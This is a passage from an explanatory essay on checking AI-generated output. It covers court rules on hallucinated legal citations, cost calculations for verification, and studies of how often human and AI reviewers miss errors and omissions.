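More recent rules address AI directly or state what a lawyer must confirm. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* is the source for the Florida rule in this table, and Williams describes the two New York rules and the American Bar Association (ABA) opinion.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Documents presented to a federal court | A reasonable inquiry |
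| Florida court rule, 2026 | Court filings | Verification that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate |
| New York model rule, June 2026 | AI-assisted filings, where a judge adopts the rule | Careful review, and independent steps to ensure that nothing is fabricated |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512, 2024 | Lawyers' use of generative AI | Verification in proportion to the tool and the task |
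| New York courts' interim AI policy, 2025 | Judges and court staff | No reliance on general-purpose AI for legal research or writing, for which the policy deems it unsuitable |

The three rules on filings don't require a lawyer to check everything a model produces. A lawyer can ask for twenty possible arguments, discard nineteen and check only the one that goes into the brief. Within the brief, though, the Florida and New York rules don't allow a lawyer to check only a sample of the citations, because the lawyer can't honestly certify the ones left unchecked.

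For these filings, the duty premise leads to checking every citation, but the error rate has little to do with it. The Florida rule would still apply to each citation if a model invented only one case in a million, just as it applies to citations from a junior who has never invented one. Someone who argues from this duty doesn't need to assume that the model's error rate is above zero.

The ABA opinion does make the error rate relevant, because it allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Williams objects that lawyers have too little evidence for this. Existing studies measured how often particular tools failed at one point in time, and their methods differ too much to compare the results. A lawyer who can't test a tool herself then has to check everything or accept a significant risk. A small trial like the solicitor's could provide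 some evidence, but only for similar work. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who succeeds with a tool on short documents and then relies on it for arguments drawn from long ones.

The New York courts' policy for their own staff restricts the use of AI instead of relying on checks of its output. It treats uses such as translation and transcription as less sensitive. Under separate guidance, judges are to validate AI output independently before relying on it.

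Rules about filings can miss some harmful errors. If a lawyer relies on a model's wrong answer about a deadline and drops a client's claim as too late, the client loses the claim even though nothing false reaches a court. The general duty of competence is more relevant here than any rule about signatures. The cost rule is too, because the client's loss may be large.

#### Whether penalties make lawyers check

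A fine gives a lawyer a financial reason to check, even if someone else would bear the loss from an error. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. Under the cost rule, with an error rate of 1% and a $10 check that catches 80% of errors, the penalty alone justifies checking if its expected amount exceeds $1,250 per error left in a brief. The $5,000 penalty that the lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay would be enough by itself if courts noticed more than a quarter of such errors.

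AFP reports that in a more recent case, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. That fine is below the $1,250 threshold, even if courts notice every error. But a lawyer caught citing fake cases also loses credibility with the court. The error rate may also be much higher than 1%. At 17%, the lowest rate for any of the legal research tools tested in 2024, the threshold falls to about $74.

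Penalties haven't made everyone check. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions from around the world that involve hallucinated material. It had 206 cases in July 2025, when NPR (2025) reported on it, and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. When the legal software company Vaquill consulted it on October 12, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Williams cites more than 2,293.

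The count is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, so errors that nobody noticed are missing. The database also covers people who represent themselves, and they may not know the rules. Part of the increase must come from wider use of AI. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which a detector flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from 2026.

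### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because the more efficient it makes their work, the more they need to verify the results by hand. The calculation behind this, quoted by Xira, subtracts the cost of manual verification from the savings in time and money.

Suppose a research memo takes a lawyer five hours to write. With a model, she spends half an hour producing a draft and then ten minutes checking each of its 20 citations. The checking takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so she saves 1 hour and 10 minutes. But she also has to consider what the draft leaves out. Williams points out that a reviewer can compare a citation with its source, but can find a missing case only by redoing the research. If that takes three more hours, the memo takes nearly two hours longer than it would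 have without the model.

This calculation understates the benefit of using the model if someone would have checked the memo anyway, because only the additional checking should count against the model. Suppose a junior would have spent five hours writing the memo and a partner an hour and a half reviewing it, for a total of six and a half hours. The model's draft, with its citations checked, takes 3 hours and 50 minutes, which saves 2 hours and 40 minutes.

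Yuvaraj presents the verification-value paradox as a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). As an example of what errors can cost outside court, the article reports that the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that allegedly contained AI-generated mistakes. A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the paper offers no robust new evidence, and that lawyers use AI for particular parts of a case, some of which benefit more than others.

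The critic is right that the answer depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) likewise describes verification as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. The paradox is therefore most plausible for the work that lawyers most need to check. It is much less plausible for a first draft of a routine email, which the sender can check from memory in a few seconds.

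Even where the paradox holds, it doesn't make unchecked output any safer. It means the user must also consider doing the work without the model, because the cost rule covers only whether to check an output that already exists. If an output needs a check, and producing and checking it would take longer than doing the job by hand, working by hand is the better choice.

Using the model for only part of a task is often better than using it for the whole task or not at all. Williams lists this as an option for a lawyer who knows how the tool performs on that part and can verify the result. For the memo, the lawyer could find the cases herself and have the model draft the text around them. She would still have to check that the draft describes each case correctly, but she would already have read the cases.

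Better software could also reduce the work of checking, although LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj doesn't expect automated systems to solve the problem. Lawyers already have adequate tools for checking citations, according to Williams. Checking whether a case supports the argument is harder to automate. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a test on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which the researchers had inserted hallucinations. The best model scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Every system had the most trouble with misrepresented content, such as a real case cited for something the court didn't decide. The researchers consider this the kind of hallucination most likely to change the outcome of a case, and for now a lawyer has to read the cited case to find it.

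## What human checkers catch and miss

The cost calculations assumed that a check catches 80% of errors. Few organisations know the real figure for their own staff, and it depends on what people do when they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which about 75% of people who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many errors people find.

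### Three ways to check one sentence

A person can reread an output to see whether it sounds right, confirm that a cited source exists, or read the source to see whether it supports the claim. Suppose a model writes this sentence about the 2024 study of legal research tools:

> In *Hallucination-Free?* (2021), Magesh, Surani and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 33% of its responses, or about half.

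The paper is real, but the sentence contains three mistakes.

1. Someone who rereads the sentence can notice that 33% isn't about half.
2. Someone who looks up the paper will see that it exists but dates from 2024.
3. Someone who reads the results will find that 33% was the rate for Westlaw's tool. The rate for Lexis+ AI was 17%.

A checker who stops after looking up the paper will correct the fraction and the date. The sentence is then more convincing, because it has a correct citation and no contradictions, but it still gives the wrong rate for the product.

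Rereading is a weak check because false sentences from a model usually read well. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations strongly influence how people judge a model's output, and can hide factual errors. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) found that participants' brain responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they recognised the hallucination. Readers who miss an error may therefore have no feeling that something is wrong.

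Experts can miss errors too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists reviewed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, they rarely noticed invented citation details. When they did, it was by chance, as when one expert saw a mistake in their own name.

### How many known errors people miss

Researchers can measure what checkers miss only if they already know where the errors are. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. Each person judged 15 short answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced some correct answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong.

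One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a word-matching search program ranked as closest to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong.

Irons and colleagues report how many answers each group accepted and how many it judged correctly, so we can estimate how many errors each group missed. Accepting a correct answer counts toward both figures, so subtracting the second from the first gives the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number rejected. Per 100 answers, the group with AI explanations accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly, so it accepted 5.7 more wrong answers than it rejected. With 30 wrong answers per 100, it accepted about 18 of them and rejected about 12.

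| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but people who read AI explanations missed more than half of the errors. They still scored 81% because most of the answers were correct. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

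These participants had little at stake, and professionals might check more carefully. Most experiments with professionals come from medicine, and there seems to be no comparable one with lawyers or journalists. A miss rate of 20% or 30% for the solicitor is therefore a guess based on studies of other people.

### Automation bias

The results with AI explanations are an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

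Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Some of the gap within each group may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones hurting. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated diagnostic study, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. The review also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

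AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

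Those experiments tested diagnosis, which isn't quite the same as correcting a draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten junior doctors at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each patient had two summaries, one by a physician and one by an AI system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The doctors read the patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it.

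Senior doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They found that the physician's version had fewer hallucinations and other false entries in 52 evaluations, the AI's had fewer in 19, and there was no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI summaries were more complete. Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to leave in more errors. But the AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing, and comparing the edited versions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

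### What happens when errors are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if no machine is advising them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005, in research prompted by airport baggage screening. In a typical experiment, participants look for a T among many Ls and say whether they found one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

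They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they required much more evidence before reporting one. This shift was not reliably smaller in professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer mind wandering as a more familiar explanation, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

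Checkers have some reason to become more reluctant to report errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article wrongly rejected about 9% of correct answers. If they checked 10,000 answers with the same accuracy, and 1% were wrong, they would reject about 900 correct answers and catch about 74 of the 100 errors. After enough false alarms, most people would become slower to object and would miss more errors.

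#### Does the effect apply to reading?

Applying this effect to AI text is an inference from experiments on visual search. Irons et al. and Dratsch et al. each made about 30% of the answers wrong, so their results don't show what checkers would do if only 1% were wrong. A direct test would have people check the same kind of AI text with errors in 30% of the claims, and then in 1%.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect when people check AI output. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct summaries will probably expect the next one to be correct too, and the mind can wander while reading at least as easily as while searching for a letter T. Most of the visual search studies put targets in 2% to 5% of displays, which is within the range of error rates that AI users may face.

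The effect could be weaker among reviewers of AI text than in the laboratory, or absent. The best reason to think so is that reviewers seldom find out right away when they miss an error, and may never find out. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when participants learned after every trial whether they were right. In separate experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report a category as it grew rarer.

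### How much risk a check leaves

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of the errors. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is:

1% × 30% = 0.3%

In 10,000 outputs, reviewers catch 70 errors and miss 30. This is a large improvement, but the errors they miss will tend to be the hardest to see.

If reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer, some of the benefit of a better model disappears. The miss rates in this table are invented.

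| Outputs wrong | Errors missed | Still wrong after review | Outputs reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 22 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 143 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% | 2,500 |

Between the first two rows, the model's error rate falls by four fifths, but the rate of errors reaching the reader falls by only two fifths. The better model is still safer, and a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time would pass on fewer errors than the one in the middle row even if nobody reviewed its work.

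*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, the figures in the last column mean that a reviewer in the middle row would work for almost 11 hours between caught errors, and a reviewer in the bottom row for about 188 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses the visual search research to argue that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking less accurate output, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. This second argument is about incentives, so it could hold even if the low-prevalence effect didn't apply to text.

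A required check can become a formality. The reviewer opens the document, sees nothing odd and approves it without comparing it with its sources. The next person to use it assumes the reviewer made that comparison, and may rely on it more than on an unapproved draft.

### Ways to improve checking

The best direct evidence supports showing the relevant passage next to each claim. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given three paragraphs took 28% less time than people given the full article, with similar overall accuracy. They may have done slightly worse on lists and summaries, though chance could explain the difference. After the NYU Langone study, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker to link each fact in a draft to the doctor's note it came from.

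Links can also make readers too trusting. In an experiment reported in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to judge statements more accurate when they came with citations. The extra trust did no harm there because all the statements were correct. But a model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, and readers who treat the link as proof would miss the error.

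A reviewer can also work from a list instead of reading straight through. The experts who had rarely noticed invented citation details found many more hallucinations when they had a structured list of possible errors. They used the list in their second evaluation, so practice may explain part of the gain. A list of the claims in a document should also help, because readers overlook claims as well as errors. HalluHard's annotators, for example, missed some claims.

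Planting known errors can keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed trials with known targets into a visual search task and told participants afterwards how they had done. Participants then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was of the same type. A law firm that plants only wrong dates might therefore train its reviewers to find wrong dates and little else. Earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback also helped but led to more false alarms.

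Planted errors can also be used to estimate how often a reviewer misses errors. If a firm plants 20 errors in lease summaries and a reviewer finds 14, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. That is imprecise, but better than assuming the reviewer catches everything. The firm has to record each planted error and, before sending a summary to a client, remove any the reviewer missed.

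If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9%, and the 0.3% in the example falls to 0.09%. But two people may overlook the same plausible error, and each may relax because the other is also checking. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, pairs of people searching together did no better at finding rare targets. Reviewers who work separately may do better. The annotators of the dictated medical notes, for example, each caught errors that the other had missed.

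The second reviewer could be another model. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms. There might have been many, and someone would have to check each one.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians that tested whether warnings from other models help people who use ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the recommendations contained a serious error. Some physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, and an accuracy score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations, though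 the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which of the cues helped.

This result seems to conflict with Irons and colleagues' finding that AI explanations made people miss more errors. The difference is probably that those explanations mostly supported the answer, while a red light shows readers where to be suspicious. A green light on a wrong answer could still mislead them.

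Limits on how much each person reviews are harder to support with experiments. Forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets in the visual search studies, so extra time alone may not be enough. But too little time makes a proper check impossible. The group with full articles took 46 seconds per claim, so 100 short claims would take about 77 minutes. The HalluHard annotators needed ten hours for about 120 claims from academic papers, so 100 of those would take more than eight hours. At either pace, a reviewer couldn't properly check ten 100-claim documents in a working day.

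### What a model leaves out

Someone who correctly checks every stated claim can still miss an omission, because there is no claim to check. Suppose a checker corrects the sentence about Lexis+ AI to give the right year and the right rate, 17%. The sentence still leaves out that the researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so a reader could take 17% for the rate in everyday use.

AI checkers also have difficulty with omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which he had created by deleting information from the papers.

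In medical notes, omissions are often more common than hallucinations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 notes that an AI tool had drafted from recorded consultations. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration. About 5% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. Unlike most checkers, these physicians had been at the consultation and could remember what was said.

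Song and colleagues found six omissions in the 50 emergency discharge drafts from Seoul. They then looked at the notes six physicians had written by hand for the same six cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item as the draft, which suggests that many of the missing details weren't important. It could also mean that a physician reviewing the draft would be unlikely to notice the omission.

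To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source instead of the draft. Before reading a summary, the solicitor could list what any lease summary must cover, such as the rent, the term, repairs and break clauses, then look for each item in the lease. If the lease has a break clause and the summary doesn't mention it, she will notice. The list won't reveal a clause she didn't think to include, so she would still have to read all of an unusual lease.

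Checking a summary against the whole source document can still miss omissions. The medical news service epocrates reports that missing information was the most common fault of one hospital summary tool. Some of the missing details were ones the model hadn't identified as important, and a doctor could catch those by carefully comparing the draft with the clinical notes behind it. That comparison would not have revealed others, which came from laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes or from events after the tool had produced its overnight draft.
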